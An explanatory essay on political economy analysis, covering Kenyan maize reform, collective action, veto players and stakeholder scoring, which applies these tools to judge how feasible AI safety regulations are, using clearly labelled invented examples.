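# Political economy analysis and the feasibility of AI safety policies

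## What is political economy analysis, and when is a policy achievable?

Political economy analysis (PEA) is the structured study of who gains and who loses from a reform, what power they have, and which rules and rewards shape their response. Development agencies such as the World Bank have used it since the early 2000s to judge which reforms a government is likely to adopt and carry out. According to GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, the analysis should give agencies realistic expectations of what they can achieve, over what period and at what risk. The same questions apply to any policy that disadvantages people who can resist it, including rules on artificial intelligence (AI) safety.

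Technically sound reforms have repeatedly failed because people with power lose from them. Political economy analysis is a response to this problem, which the World Bank encountered on a large scale in the 1980s and 1990s.

### The failures of adjustment lending

In 1980 the Bank began "structural adjustment" lending, which gave governments money in return for changing their economic policies, for example by freeing prices, opening trade or selling state companies. Kenya was the first country in sub-Saharan Africa to receive such a loan, and one reform the Bank wanted there concerned maize, the staple grain. A state body, the National Cereals and Produce Board, had a monopoly on buying maize, which the government protected by restricting how much grain private traders could move between districts.

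The economic case against this arrangement was strong. O'Brien and Ryan (1999), in *Aid and Reform in Africa*, a World Bank case study, put the board's accumulated debts in 1987 at 5% of Kenya's GDP. Seven official inquiries between the Second World War and the 1980s had recommended a smaller role for the state, as had the government's own development plan for 1979–84. But large farmers benefited from the board, which paid a high fixed price and paid them promptly to keep their political support. Small farmers might wait months for their money, pay a bribe, or sell cheaply to a bigger neighbour.

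In 1982 the government promised the Bank that it would review maize marketing and act on the results. When it did not, the Bank held back $50 million of the $130.9 million loan for nine months. The government then kept its promise "only to the letter", as O'Brien and Ryan put it, and later reimposed the controls. Reform began again in April 1991, when a ministry allowed traders to move 44 bags, one lorry load, without a permit, but the board revoked the permission in July. The reform resumed early in 1992, but the president cancelled it by decree in November, citing a drought. Other donors had been paying for the board to expand, and its staff tripled between 1980 and 1987. Paul Collier, then head of the Bank's research group, wrote that Kenya had sold the Bank the same agricultural reform five times in 15 years (Collier (2001), in *Consensus Building, Knowledge, and Conditionality*; he had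 counted four in 1997).

Kenya was an extreme case of a common pattern. In a 1993 report, the Bank's evaluators rated only 39 of 68 adjustment programmes satisfactory, according to a Commonwealth document, and found that in about 57% of them the borrowing government had little commitment to the reforms. The best statistical evidence comes from *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (Dollar and Svensson, 2000), which studied 220 programmes, 36% of which the evaluators had judged failures. Failed and successful loans carried almost the same number of conditions, 44 and 45 on average. Failed loans received about 50% more supervision, because Bank staff tried to rescue them. After allowing for this tendency, Dollar and Svensson found no sign that the Bank's effort affected the outcome. They found that domestic politics did affect it. Programmes succeeded more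 often under elected governments, and failed more often where there was political instability, deep ethnic division or a long-serving leader.

Using only the political variables, Dollar and Svensson's model classified 75% of programmes correctly, a modest gain over the 64% that would come from guessing "success" every time. Every programme in the data was backed by a loan, so the study cannot show whether lending itself made reform more likely. But it does undermine the belief that a lender could secure reform by adding conditions or working harder.

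Collier's explanation was that a government that does not want a reform has little reason to keep it once the money has arrived, while one that does want it rarely needs the money. The aid also relieved the financial crises that might otherwise have forced a change. *The Role of Political Economy Analysis in Development Policy Operations* (2016), a review by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, reports that by the end of the 1990s a consensus had formed that adjustment lending had often under-delivered because its designers ignored political realities. Agencies then began to build formal frameworks for studying those realities before they lent.

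### Interests, institutions, incentives and ideas

Most versions of the analysis rest on four concepts. An actor's *interests* are what it stands to gain or lose from a policy. In the maize case, large farmers had an interest in the board's high price, and the finance ministry had an interest in ending the board's losses.

*Institutions* are the rules under which actors decide. Formal institutions, such as constitutions, laws and voting procedures, determine whose consent a change needs (political scientists call these actors veto players). Informal institutions are customs and understandings that people follow even though they aren't written into law. Kenya's board, for example, formally guaranteed to buy all the maize that farmers supplied, but how soon it paid them depended partly on their political influence. GSDRC notes that such informal practices often explain why formal institutions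 do not work as intended, and cautions against assuming that "best practice" from one country will work in another.

*Incentives* are the rewards and penalties that lead an actor to support, oppose or ignore a reform, and they can conflict with the actor's longer-term interests. For example, in 2005 the World Bank lent the Dominican Republic money to support the government's own plan for rescuing its electricity sector, which was losing money because tariffs did not cover costs and many customers did not pay. A solvent power company was in the government's interest, but voters had come to expect cheap electricity, and politicians knew that breaking an agreement with foreign lenders would have few consequences for them. World Bank IEG found that tariffs stayed far too low and that the programme achieved no substantial results.

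*Ideas* are beliefs about what counts as a problem and what a government may properly do about it. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson thought they played a large part in making new policy. According to *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980), Wilson held that the most important new policies follow a change in public opinion, which organised groups can rarely bring about on their own. He attributed such changes to dramatic events, exceptional leadership, new political elites and the mass media. In the 1960s the US Congress passed car safety laws over the objections of well-organised businesses. An analyst who had looked only at the balance of organised interests would have expected those laws to fail.

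### Why small groups often defeat large ones

Car safety is a striking case because it contradicts the usual expectation. The economist Mancur Olson explained that expectation in 1965 with what is now known as the collective action problem. When a group wins a favourable policy, every member benefits, including those who did nothing. Each member therefore has a reason to "free ride", or leave the work to others.

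A little notation shows why size matters. Let *V* be the total value of a policy to a group, *n* the number of members who share it equally, *p* the amount by which one member's effort raises the chance of success, and *c* the cost of that effort. A member who thinks only of personal gain will take part if

*p* × *V* / *n* > *c*

As *n* grows, each member's share shrinks, and one person's effort usually makes less difference. Large groups can overcome the problem by offering benefits only to members, which Olson called selective incentives. Small groups whose members each have a large stake often don't need these incentives.

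American sugar policy is the standard everyday example. The federal government keeps the domestic price high, partly by restricting imports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Sugar Program* (2023) that the policy costs consumers more than producers gain, for a net loss of around $1 billion a year. GAO found that growers receive an estimated $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion in additional benefits. Consumers pay an extra $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion, according to studies cited in Food Business News' *GAO report cites deficiencies in US sugar policy*.

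That is about $7 to $10 a year for each person in the US. Even if one shopper's letter to Congress raised the chance of repeal by a full percentage point, which is far more than is realistic, it would be worth only about ten cents to the shopper, less than the price of a stamp. The same percentage point is worth $1,000 to a grower who earns an extra $100,000 a year from the programme, so joining a growers' association makes sense.

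Wilson thought Olson's logic covered only some policies. He sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few people or on many. He developed the theory further in the final chapter of a 1980 book. Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation* recounts that, for this book, he had sent students into government agencies to test the theory of regulatory capture, which says that an industry steers regulation towards its own interests. The names in the table are Wilson's, and the examples come from *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter by the political scientist Charles Cameron.

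| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Client politics | Sugar price supports |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing tax loopholes |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest group politics | Workplace safety rules, with unions against employers |
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | The creation of Social Security in 1935 |

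Capture is common in client politics. From 1938 the US Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. Until the late 1970s it used that power to keep out new competitors and protect the profits of the airlines, which had organised while passengers had not. In entrepreneurial politics the reformer starts at a disadvantage, because the losers know who they are but most of the winners do not. It is named after the political entrepreneur, often a legislator or campaigner, who rouses or organises the winners.

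The grid is a first sketch, and two objections affect how to use it. Cameron argues that politics partly determines how costs and benefits are spread, so he sorts policies by whether supporters and opponents have *organised*. Whether a group is organised can change. People with rare diseases had little political weight until Representative Henry Waxman and others helped them to organise, after which Congress subsidised drugs for them. Gustavsson objects that a policy's cell in the grid depends on what the policy is compared with. Compared with having no income tax, a high Swedish tax rate takes from a few people and gives to many. But when parliament debates cutting that rate from 65% to 60%, the participants see a benefit for a few at the expense of the majority. For most political fights, the right comparison is current law.

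### Three tests of achievability

Calling a policy "achievable" can mean that a government could enact it (*adoption*), that officials and companies would then carry it out in substance (*implementation*), or that it would survive later attempts to undo it (*durability*).

Reforms can fail at any of these points. The Dominican tariff reform had the government's formal agreement but failed at implementation. So did a later Kenyan plan to reform agricultural institutions. The December 2002 election created an opening for it, but the governing coalition soon unravelled, and *The Politics of Revitalising Agriculture in Kenya* (Poulton and Kanyinga, 2014) found almost no progress after eight years. The US Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 failed on durability. Officials and policy specialists designed it to improve health insurance for the elderly, with higher premiums for the better-off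 among them. Opposition spread after it passed, and Congress repealed it.

The tests can also conflict. Kenya's economic officials often drafted reforms within a very small circle so that the losers would have no time to mobilise. O'Brien and Ryan judge that this worked to a considerable degree, but the ministries left out of the drafting had little commitment to the result, and some good policies made no progress. Kenya's removal of general price controls, by contrast, passed all three tests. A few officials pursued it year after year, businesses strongly supported it, the last controls were gone by 1994, and the government kept to the change in 1996–98 while other reforms stalled. The country and the lenders were the same as in the maize case, but the interests for and against reform were different.

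Feasibility is also a matter of degree. Dollar and Svensson estimated that a newly elected government starting a reform had a 95% chance of success, other things being equal, against about 65% for an authoritarian leader who had held power for 13 years. A reformer might reasonably accept much worse odds if the benefits were large enough.

The odds also depend on who is acting, when, and with what means:

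- **The actor.** Kenya's finance ministry and central bank could change interest rates and price controls largely by themselves. Freeing the maize trade required the cooperation of other ministries, the board and the president.
- **The period.** In 1990 a World Bank programme aimed only to improve how Kenya managed its import and foreign exchange licences, and even that made little headway. After a financial crisis in early 1993, the government freed virtually all foreign transactions within about a year.
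- **The means.** A bill to close one tax loophole usually meets an organised loser and no organised winner. The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed dozens together and cut tax rates, and in Cameron's account this brought in organised supporters who wanted the lower rates.

A claim that some policy is "politically impossible" is therefore incomplete until it specifies these three things.

### The AI safety measures

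AI safety rules aim to stop people from using advanced AI systems to cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also aim to stop the systems from acting against their developers' and users' intentions in ways that people cannot correct.

Many of these rules would place visible costs on a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, while the benefits would spread across the whole public. That is Wilson's entrepreneurial politics, the harder position for a reformer. The same companies are also well placed to turn regulation to their advantage: *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the argument about concentrated and diffuse interests to large technology firms and describes them as "ideally situated" to obtain favourable legislation. Seven measures cover most of what governments have considered, from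 light duties of disclosure to outright prohibition:

- **Published safety frameworks:** a developer must publish how it tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them.
- **Incident reporting:** a developer must tell the authorities when a model causes or nearly causes serious harm.
- **Independent audits:** outside experts check whether a developer's safety practices match its commitments and the law.
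- **Approval before release:** a developer may not release an advanced model until a public authority has agreed.
- **Liability:** a developer must compensate people whom its models harm, under conditions that the law sets.
- **Chip export controls:** a government restricts sales abroad of the specialised processors that train and run advanced models.
- **Limits or bans on development:** a government caps how capable AI systems may become, or forbids companies to build certain kinds at all.

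## How do development agencies carry out the analysis?

Aid agencies have written many guides to political economy analysis since 2000, most of which cover similar topics. Early studies described the politics of a whole country, but later ones usually start from a single problem, such as a government's repeated failure to reform its power sector, and end with advice on what to do about it.

### From whole countries to single problems

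The UK's Department for International Development (DFID) produced the first of its "Drivers of Change" studies in Bangladesh in June 2002. DFID wanted to find out how reforms that benefit poor people come about and last, and what blocks them. Its *Political Economy Analysis How To Note* (2009) sorts the causes into structures, institutions and agents. Structures are long-term conditions that are hard to influence, such as natural resources, geography and population trends. Agents are the people and organisations involved, from politicians and trade unions to the donors themselves.

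DFID left most of the work to its country offices. The Dhaka office ran the Bangladesh study with very little involvement from headquarters, according to *Lessons learned on the use of Power and Drivers of Change Analyses*, a review for donor governments by Dahl-Østergaard, Unsworth and colleagues (2005). A small central team, which DFID set up in 2003 and closed 15 months later, gave advice but had no fully developed method. By 2009 DFID had studied more than 25 countries, and it acknowledged that the methods had been inconsistent.

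Sweden's aid agency, Sida, took up this kind of analysis after an evaluation of its support to Ethiopia from 1996 to 2001 found little progress against hunger or poverty. Staff recognised that they did not understand who held power there. Sida published its first "power analysis", on Ethiopia, in 2003. Its studies tended to focus on the links between poverty, human rights and democracy. In Tanzania, for example, Sida wanted to look beyond the official party line and explore powerlessness as a cause of poverty.

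The Dutch foreign ministry first used a framework for assessing how stable a state was. Its 2008 Strategic Governance and Corruption Analysis built on the British and Swedish work but had a more uniform structure and put more emphasis on practical conclusions. Sue Unsworth, DFID's chief governance adviser in the early 2000s, wrote the 2008 framework.

The World Bank moved the starting point of the analysis from the country to the problem. In *Problem-Driven Governance and Political Economy Analysis*, Fritz, Kaiser and Levy (2009) told Bank staff to work in three steps. An analyst first collects evidence of a poor result that seems to have political causes, then maps the ministries, laws and procedures involved, both on paper and in practice. Finally, the analyst examines why nobody has fixed the problem by studying who benefits from it and what happened to earlier reforms. The second and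 third steps help to establish, respectively, what a government could carry out and who would support it.

Fritz and colleagues also distinguished three options. The "first-best" reform is the one a textbook would recommend, and the "default" is what will happen if nobody intervenes. A "feasible" reform improves on the default but may fall short of the first-best. They argued that the first-best reform can lose its advantage, or even do harm, if a government carries out only part of it or later reverses it. *Political economy analysis, aid effectiveness and the art of development management* (Copestake and Williams, 2012) describes the change from DFID's approach to the Bank's as a move towards more focused and practical analysis that kept much the same underlying categories.

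USAID, the main US aid agency until 2025, published a guide to "applied" political economy analysis in 2018. The agency's studies could cover a country, a sector or one project, and a project's own staff often did much of the work. In a Nigerian water programme, specialists from the contractor's head office helped with the first two of six state-level studies. The local team then carried out the other four with remote coaching.

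In 2023 the UK Foreign Office, which absorbed DFID in 2020, issued a new guide with the Thinking and Working Politically Community of Practice, a network of specialists. The guide, *Understanding political economy analysis and thinking and working politically* (Whaites, Piron and colleagues, 2023), treats a political economy study as one part of a broader way of working. Thinking and working politically (TWP) means basing a programme on continuing political analysis, local knowledge and readiness to change course.

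### A study step by step

One of the guide's cases concerns counterfeit seed. In a country that Whaites and colleagues don't name, a certification scheme meant to keep fake seed off the market had many failures. Traders could make very high profits by selling ordinary grain as certified seed, or by mixing the two and charging the full price. With a donor's support, a coalition of seed companies, their trade association and the government commissioned a study.

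The first step is to frame a question that does not assume its own answer. The coalition wanted to understand why reducing counterfeit seed was so difficult. Whaites and colleagues warn against questions such as "why is there no political will to improve business regulations", and suggest asking what the main barriers to reform are. According to *The Beginner's Guide to PEA*, an earlier British guide, donors habitually blamed a lack of political will when reforms they had funded stalled.

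Inaction can also result from a collective action problem. Each ministry that would gain from a reform may wait for another to take the political risk, and an outsider can mistake the delay for obstruction or corruption. Helping the ministries agree on a joint plan may then achieve more than pressing a minister to show commitment.

Next, the analyst examines structures, rules and actors. In the seed study, analysts compared how the regulations and the market should have worked with what people did every day, then mapped each participant's power. Informal rules need close attention because they can vary over short distances. For example, senior officials may expect payment for a promotion in one ministry but not in the one next door. Actors may also have non-financial motives, such as a belief strong enough to make them support a measure that costs them money.

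The third step is to explain why the problem persists. Analysts keep asking "why?" of each answer, and look for similar places where the problem does not occur. In the seed case, the profits explained why traders cheated, but not how the abuse worked or why it had lasted so long. Mapping the participants showed the coalition which of them had strong reasons to block a change, and what those reasons were. Sometimes the reason is a trade-off that outsiders rarely notice. For example, a leader who promotes army officers on merit instead of loyalty may get a better army but lose an important source of power.

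The team then looks for a realistic route from the present situation to the result it wants, which Whaites and colleagues call a pathway of change. One of the seed coalition's solutions was a scratch card in each packet, which farmers could use to check that the seed was genuine by phoning a free number. Buyers no longer had to rely entirely on the certification scheme, and seed companies could learn how the crop was doing during the season. Whaites and colleagues do not report how far counterfeiting fell.

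The route may depend on timing. In another country, with a closed political system, analysts concluded that leading politicians had little interest in better public services and that ministers reacted only to major public failures. They also saw room for local proposals that did not threaten anyone's income or power. When a scandal broke over poor results at a secondary school, the project gave a civil society group the means to publicise its case. The education ministry agreed to changes for the affected pupils and later made further reforms.

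A team may also find that no route to reform exists. One multilateral body was helping a conflict-affected state revise its provisional constitution. The project made progress on grammar and contradictory clauses, but the country's leaders had not agreed how to share power and revenue. Those who benefited from the existing arrangement had no reason to reopen it. Once the staff recognised this, they closed the project and advised donors to wait for the central political decisions before offering more help.

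The last step is to revise, because political conditions change and even a good study can soon be out of date. Whaites and colleagues suggest that staff check whether their assumptions about how change will happen still hold, in anything from a weekly discussion in team meetings to an annual workshop. If the assumptions don't hold, the team should drop some activities, add others or move the money. The constitutional project did this late, after it had spent time on clauses that mattered little.

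### Finding the opponent

Identifying the actors can be the hardest part of a study. In another unnamed country, heavily dependent on aid, an agency was supporting a series of economic reforms that were repeatedly vetoed as they moved through the political process. The agency's staff thought the proposals were technically sound, and could not tell who was stopping them or why.

The agency hired a local think tank to carry out network mapping, which records who is involved in a decision, where each person stands and how they are connected. The researchers traced the veto to a powerful actor outside the formal structure of ministries, whom an organisation chart would not have shown. Lobbying the responsible ministers harder would not have reached this actor. The agency changed whom it tried to persuade, and Whaites and colleagues report that this made the reform more feasible.

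The guide's account leaves out who the actor was and what the agency offered, so outsiders cannot check it. They cannot check the guide's other anonymous cases either. Those cases illustrate the method but are weak evidence of how often it succeeds.

Software can now do part of the mapping. Foreign Office analysts and a British embassy tested a program that searches news articles for names and draws the connections between them. From more than 11,000 articles published between January 2021 and February 2022, it produced a map of nearly 500 politicians and other influential people. The embassy team found some unexpectedly strong links among second-rank figures and revised its plans for whom to meet. But a map built from news coverage can miss people who keep out of the news, as a hidden opponent may well do. Whaites and colleagues add that network maps show very little about structures, such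 as a country's history or sources of wealth.

### People, sources and time

An agency can use its own staff, hire consultants or combine the two. Whaites and colleagues recommend a team with political, economic and social expertise, knowledge of the sector, and at least one member who understands how the commissioning agency makes decisions. They advise against an entirely foreign team, because local members have contacts and can recognise things an outsider would miss.

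In-depth studies usually take from two weeks to several months, and go faster where earlier analysis exists. For one study of economic reform prospects, two experts, one local and one foreign, reviewed the existing research and held more than 40 confidential interviews. They did much of this work during a three-week visit, in which they met people from government, civil society and other aid agencies. They then tested their findings in three workshops.

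Most studies rely mainly on interviews, often alongside focus groups and informal conversations with journalists or politicians. Analysts can also use surveys and economic data. Since people may be mistaken or have reasons to mislead, analysts "triangulate", or check each claim against different kinds of evidence. For instance, several officials might blame a failed programme on uncommitted leaders, while the budget shows that the ministry never had the money or technical staff to run it.

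The analysts' own views are another source of error. Whaites and colleagues suggest that analysts consult people they usually disagree with, and warn that a study will suffer if its commissioners have already decided what it should find. Publication can also be difficult, because a frank account of who is blocking a reform may offend the government or endanger the people interviewed. Some agencies keep the full report internal or release a redacted version.

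### A quick check for busy staff

Few officials can commission a study each time they prepare for a meeting. Everyday Political Analysis, which David Hudson, Heather Marquette and Sam Waldock published in 2016, is a short set of yes-or-no questions that one person can work through. The first step covers the interests of the people involved, or what makes them "tick". The second covers how much room there is for change and whether those who want it can bring it about.

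Whaites and colleagues describe its use after a government restructured the entire health system overnight, with no technical justification. Local development workers used the questions to work out where the main figures stood. They found that the most powerful decision-makers did not hold the most senior posts, and that some of the people who shared their concerns had little influence. The team formed an informal coalition of politicians, civil society groups and international organisations, which got the policy reversed.

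The quick method suits fast-moving events and costs almost nothing, but it relies heavily on what the user already knows. An official who has misjudged a minister's motives will probably repeat the mistake in the answers. An in-depth study allows more opportunity to correct such errors and to examine slow-moving causes that a short checklist leaves out. Agencies can therefore use an occasional full study as background and update it with the short questions.

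### Choosing anti-corruption measures that people will enforce

These guides help a team find options but leave much of the final choice to the team's judgement. SOAS-ACE, a research consortium led by SOAS University of London, applies a more explicit test to anti-corruption measures. The UK government funds the programme, which runs from 2017 to 2027, according to SOAS-ACE's *Overview and Aims*.

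In *A New Approach to Anti-Corruption*, Roy, Khan and Slota (2022) point out that most conventional programmes assume the police, courts or regulators will act once they learn of an offence. That is reasonable where few people break the rules, but where most people do, the enforcers may be too weak to act or may profit from the corruption themselves. A measure is then feasible only if other people have their own reasons to enforce the rule and enough power to do so.

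The researchers look for three characteristics. *Power* is the ability to hold out in a conflict. *Capabilities* are how people or firms earn their living, and those who do so productively are more likely to need rules that others obey. *Interests* determine whether they would support a particular rule. All three matter because a monopoly, for example, might be powerful and productive yet see no benefit in enforcement if it is already comfortable without it.

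Vocational training in Bangladesh shows how capabilities can affect corruption. Part of the trainers' pay depended on their trainees finding jobs, and some trainers invented jobs to claim the money. Among garment-industry trainers with similar skills and the same formal supervision, fraud rates ranged from almost zero to 60%. Roy and colleagues traced the difference to the factories each trainer supplied with workers. Productive factories hired trained workers and quickly noticed bad training, so their trainers had less need to cheat and less chance of getting away with it. Less productive factories preferred cheap unskilled labour. The researchers proposed helping these factories become more productive rather than adding inspections.

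*Navigating the Political Economy of Corruption* (Hudson, Bain and colleagues, 2025) explains how SOAS-ACE narrows the search in three phases. Researchers first study how power works across the country and rule out sectors where opposition is too strong. They then observe how money and influence move through a promising sector, and finally test a specific proposal against new evidence.

In Bangladesh, the team judged that stronger top-down enforcement would meet serious obstacles, but that corruption could be reduced in projects to protect villages from climate change. At the sites with less corruption, small landholders and traders were monitoring construction because they wanted to use the embankments as roads and the cyclone shelters as community centres. They had enough local standing to put pressure on politicians and contractors. A survey of more than 1,900 people at four sites supported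 the explanation that this monitoring reduced corruption, although with so few sites, other local differences may have played a part. The team proposed designing more projects with an everyday use, which would give influential villagers a reason to monitor them without provoking powerful interests in the capital.

The researchers first look for checks like these, which already work somewhere and could spread. If they find none, they ask whether some people break the rules only because following them is unreasonably hard. In rural Bangladesh, between 30% and 50% of doctors were absent from work at any given time. Some would probably never attend, but others had legitimate complaints, such as poor security for women. When researchers asked junior doctors to choose between hypothetical jobs, their answers implied that almost half would attend if conditions improved. Those doctors could then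 press the rest to attend. The figure is a prediction based on survey choices, which may differ from what doctors would do in a remote clinic.

In the hardest cases neither approach is feasible. Illegal refineries in the Niger Delta process stolen oil, and the theft costs an estimated £3 billion a year. Members of the security services profit, and the proceeds sometimes pay for political campaigns. Local people sell meals and rooms to the workers and need the fuel for their generators. Since nobody with the power to stop the trade had an interest in doing so, Roy and colleagues recommended health care and pollution control in the short term. In the longer term, other jobs and solar power could reduce the community's dependence on the refineries.

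Mushtaq Khan, the economist who directs the consortium, calls this approach "strategic realism". He accepts that some costs and benefits of a reform are uncertain in advance, but argues that evidence about power and interests can still show which strategies are more likely to be implemented. An 18-month project with one SOAS researcher and one local partner costs about £150,000 on average. It ends with a proposal because the programme has so far concentrated on identifying measures rather than carrying them out.

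The political conditions a proposal relies on can also change. The fieldwork on the climate projects took place from 2018 to 2020, before the July 2024 uprising in Bangladesh. Hudson and colleagues expect that conditions in the sector have changed somewhat, but believe that the opportunities they found, particularly in the villages, still exist.

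## How does a map of interests become a judgement of feasibility?

A map of actors and interests does not by itself show whether a reform can pass. A reform with many supporters may fail because one opponent has a veto, and an unpopular one may pass because its opponents have more urgent concerns. To judge feasibility, analysts can add up the strength of each side, work out whose consent the reform requires and what those people would accept, or simulate the bargaining.

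### Scoring supporters and opponents

In *Political economy analysis for health*, Reich (2019) says an analysis should produce a map of the main actors, an assessment of their power and positions, and an estimate of political feasibility. He developed the method behind PolicyMaker, a computer program that produces all three. Reformers have used it in Mexico, Egypt, Tanzania and elsewhere, mostly on health policy.

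The user begins by listing everyone who could affect the policy or be affected by it, including groups that have not organised. The user then assigns each "player" one of seven positions: strong, medium or weak support, the same three degrees of opposition, or "non-mobilised" for those who have not taken a side. The strength of a position is judged by what the player has committed to it, such as money, staff time and public statements. The user also rates each player's power as high, medium or low.

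The program combines each player's position and power into one value, then adds up the values separately for supporters, opponents and the non-mobilised. If the supporters' total greatly exceeds the opponents', the policy has good prospects. If the totals are similar, or the opponents are ahead, its prospects are poor or it at least faces major challenges.

In an invented example, an analyst scores each group's power and the strength of its position on a safety bill from 1 to 3, then multiplies the two scores. A powerful AI developer that strongly opposes the bill scores 9. A second developer, with medium power and medium support, scores 4, and safety groups with strong support but little power score 3. The supporters' total is therefore 7, against 9 for the opponent. If a campaign won even weak support from the public, and the public had high power, the supporters' total would rise to 10,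 which is still too close to 9 for a confident forecast.

Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *A Guide to Health Reform* (2023) advises reformers to use stakeholder analysis to manage change, not as an end in itself. Users of PolicyMaker therefore also list strategies for strengthening supporters, mobilising the uncommitted and reducing opposition. They estimate how each strategy would change the players' positions and power, and how likely it is to work. The default likelihood is 100%, which the manual describes as optimistic. The program then recalculates the totals.

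Good strategies may also fail to overcome political obstacles. In the Dominican Republic in the 1990s, the national office for health reform used the software to assess five groups of players and came up with 11 strategies. It carried out some of them, but by late 1997 they had not been enough.

The scores are judgements. *Enhancing the use of stakeholder analysis for policy implementation research* notes that interests and positions can be straightforward to establish, while power is harder to assess. Each score also applies to only one policy. *Integration or Fragmentation of Health Care* maps the same Belgian organisations on several reforms. Two doctors' unions strongly supported a 2009 programme for people with type 2 diabetes but opposed a later plan for integrated care, so an analyst who reused their earlier scores would have wrongly counted them as supporters of the later plan.

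Adding up scores can also hide a single decisive opponent. In PolicyMaker, even a high power rating means substantial but not total influence, so no score represents a veto. Some analysts avoid this problem by sorting players into groups instead of adding up their scores. *The feasibility of universal HPV vaccination program in Shenzhen of China* rated power and position on five-point scales, then divided the players into drivers, blockers, supporters, bystanders and abstainers. This keeps a powerful opponent visible, but it doesn't show whether that opponent has the formal right to stop the policy.

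### Who must agree, and to what?

Veto player theory starts with the actors whose consent a change needs. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, divided these veto players into institutional ones, such as a president or a chamber of parliament, and partisan ones, such as the parties in a governing coalition. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, points out that the theory applies to very different political systems because it relies only on who must agree.

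Each veto player has an "ideal point", the policy it would choose if it could decide alone, and accepts any proposal that is closer to this point than the status quo is. Ganghof and Schulze, in *Institutionen und Vetospieler*, use the example of a party that wants a tax rate of 50% when the current rate is 40%. Such a party would accept any rate between 40% and 60%. In general, if the status quo is *q* and a player's ideal *i* is higher, the player accepts anything between *q* and

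2*i* − *q*

The win set is the range of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. It tends to shrink as the number of veto players grows or their preferred policies move further apart. When it is small, large changes are impossible, whatever their merits.

Political scientist Keith Krehbiel's 1998 book *Pivotal Politics* applies similar reasoning to the US Congress. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture lists the moves in order. The median legislator, who has equal numbers of colleagues on either side, proposes a bill or accepts the status quo. Three-fifths of the Senate must then agree to end a filibuster, the use of extended debate to prevent a vote. The president signs or vetoes the bill, and two-thirds of Congress can override a veto.

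At each stage, one legislator is the pivot, the last member whose vote is needed. Supporters of a stricter AI law need 60 votes in the Senate. If the 100 senators are lined up from those who want the strictest rules to those who want the weakest, the pivot is the 60th from the strict end. If that senator prefers the bill to the status quo, the 59 stricter ones generally will too. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds, so the override pivot is further towards the weak end.

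The following numbers are invented. They measure the strictness of an AI safety law from 0 to 10, and the status quo is 1.

| Actor | Ideal | Accepts in place of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| President | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Two-thirds override pivot | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Senate 60-vote pivot | 4 | 1 to 7 |
| Median in both chambers | 6 | 1 to 10 |

The president would sign any bill between 1 and 3, but Congress can override a veto of any bill below 5, because the override pivot prefers such a bill to the status quo. The median legislator wants 6 and so proposes the strictest bill that can pass, just under 5. The 60-vote rule makes no difference here, since the Senate pivot would accept a bill up to 7. If voters elected a president whose ideal was 5, the median legislator could get 6 without an override.

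The override threshold determines how much power the veto gives the president. *Veto Games* shows that, in this kind of formal model, a veto that a simple majority can override has the same effect as no veto.

If the status quo is 4, nothing can pass. The president and both pivots would reject a stricter law, and the median legislator would reject a weaker one. The same is true of any status quo from 3 to 6. A modest first law can therefore block a stricter one later. Suppose supporters settle for a law just under 3, which the president will sign. Nearly any further increase would then fail until the players or their preferences changed, even though a law of almost 5 could have passed at the start.

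The theory explains why gridlock in US politics is common but not constant, and why most laws pass with support from both parties and more than a bare majority of votes. Krehbiel set out to explain these two patterns, according to the notes on his book at adambrown.info. Based on Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Pivotal Politics* page, gridlock in his account occurs even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. But tests against the legislative record have had mixed results. For example, the 60-vote pivot explains little about lawmaking before the 1970s.

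### Where the veto calculation breaks down

Ganghof and Schulze point out that the pure theory assumes actors have full information and care only about policy. An analyst must also know each actor's ideal point, and any error in it shifts the limit of what that actor will accept by twice as much. If the override pivot's ideal point were actually 2 instead of 3, the strictest possible law would fall from 5 to 3. Legislators also have reasons to conceal their ideal points. One who would accept 5 may insist on 3, hoping for a better deal.

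Most bills also involve more than one question, so an analyst who considers only strictness can mistake a feasible law for an impossible one. Suppose the status quo has a strictness of 4 and the median legislator wants to move to 5. That would take policy one point further from the ideals of both the president and the Senate's 60-vote pivot, so both would refuse. But they might agree if the bill also gave each of them something they valued more than that point, such as faster permits for power stations.

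With several dimensions, the win set becomes an area or a volume containing many different laws that could defeat the status quo. *Veto players in presidential regimes* explains that models of this kind are meant to predict how probable change is, rather than which policy the players will agree on.

### Weighing actors by power and attention

Veto player theory also leaves out actors with no formal vote, such as companies and campaign groups. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) describes a way to include them. Experts place each actor on a scale, usually from 0 to 100, and estimate its power and its "salience", the priority it gives to the issue. An actor's weight is its power multiplied by its salience, so a powerful actor that is busy with other matters may count for less than a weaker one that cares about little else.

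In this invented example, 0 is no AI safety rule and 100 is the strictest rule under discussion.

| Actor | Position | Power | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed developer | 20 | 80 | 0.9 | 72 |
| Congressional leaders | 50 | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Supportive developer | 60 | 60 | 0.9 | 54 |
| Public | 80 | 70 | 0.2 | 14 |
| Safety groups | 90 | 20 | 1.0 | 20 |

To find the weighted median, the analyst adds the weights in order, starting from the lowest position, until the running total passes 100, half of the total weight of 200. The opposed developer brings the running total to 72 and the congressional leaders bring it to 112, so the weighted median is the leaders' position, 50.

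Now suppose a serious accident raises the public's salience from 0.2 to 0.8. The public's weight rises from 14 to 56 and the total to 242, half of which is 121. The running total at position 50 is 112, so the median moves to the supportive developer's position of 60. Nobody has changed their mind about the rule, and the public still does not get the 80 it wants. If the accident had raised the public's salience to less than about 0.54, the median would have stayed at 50.

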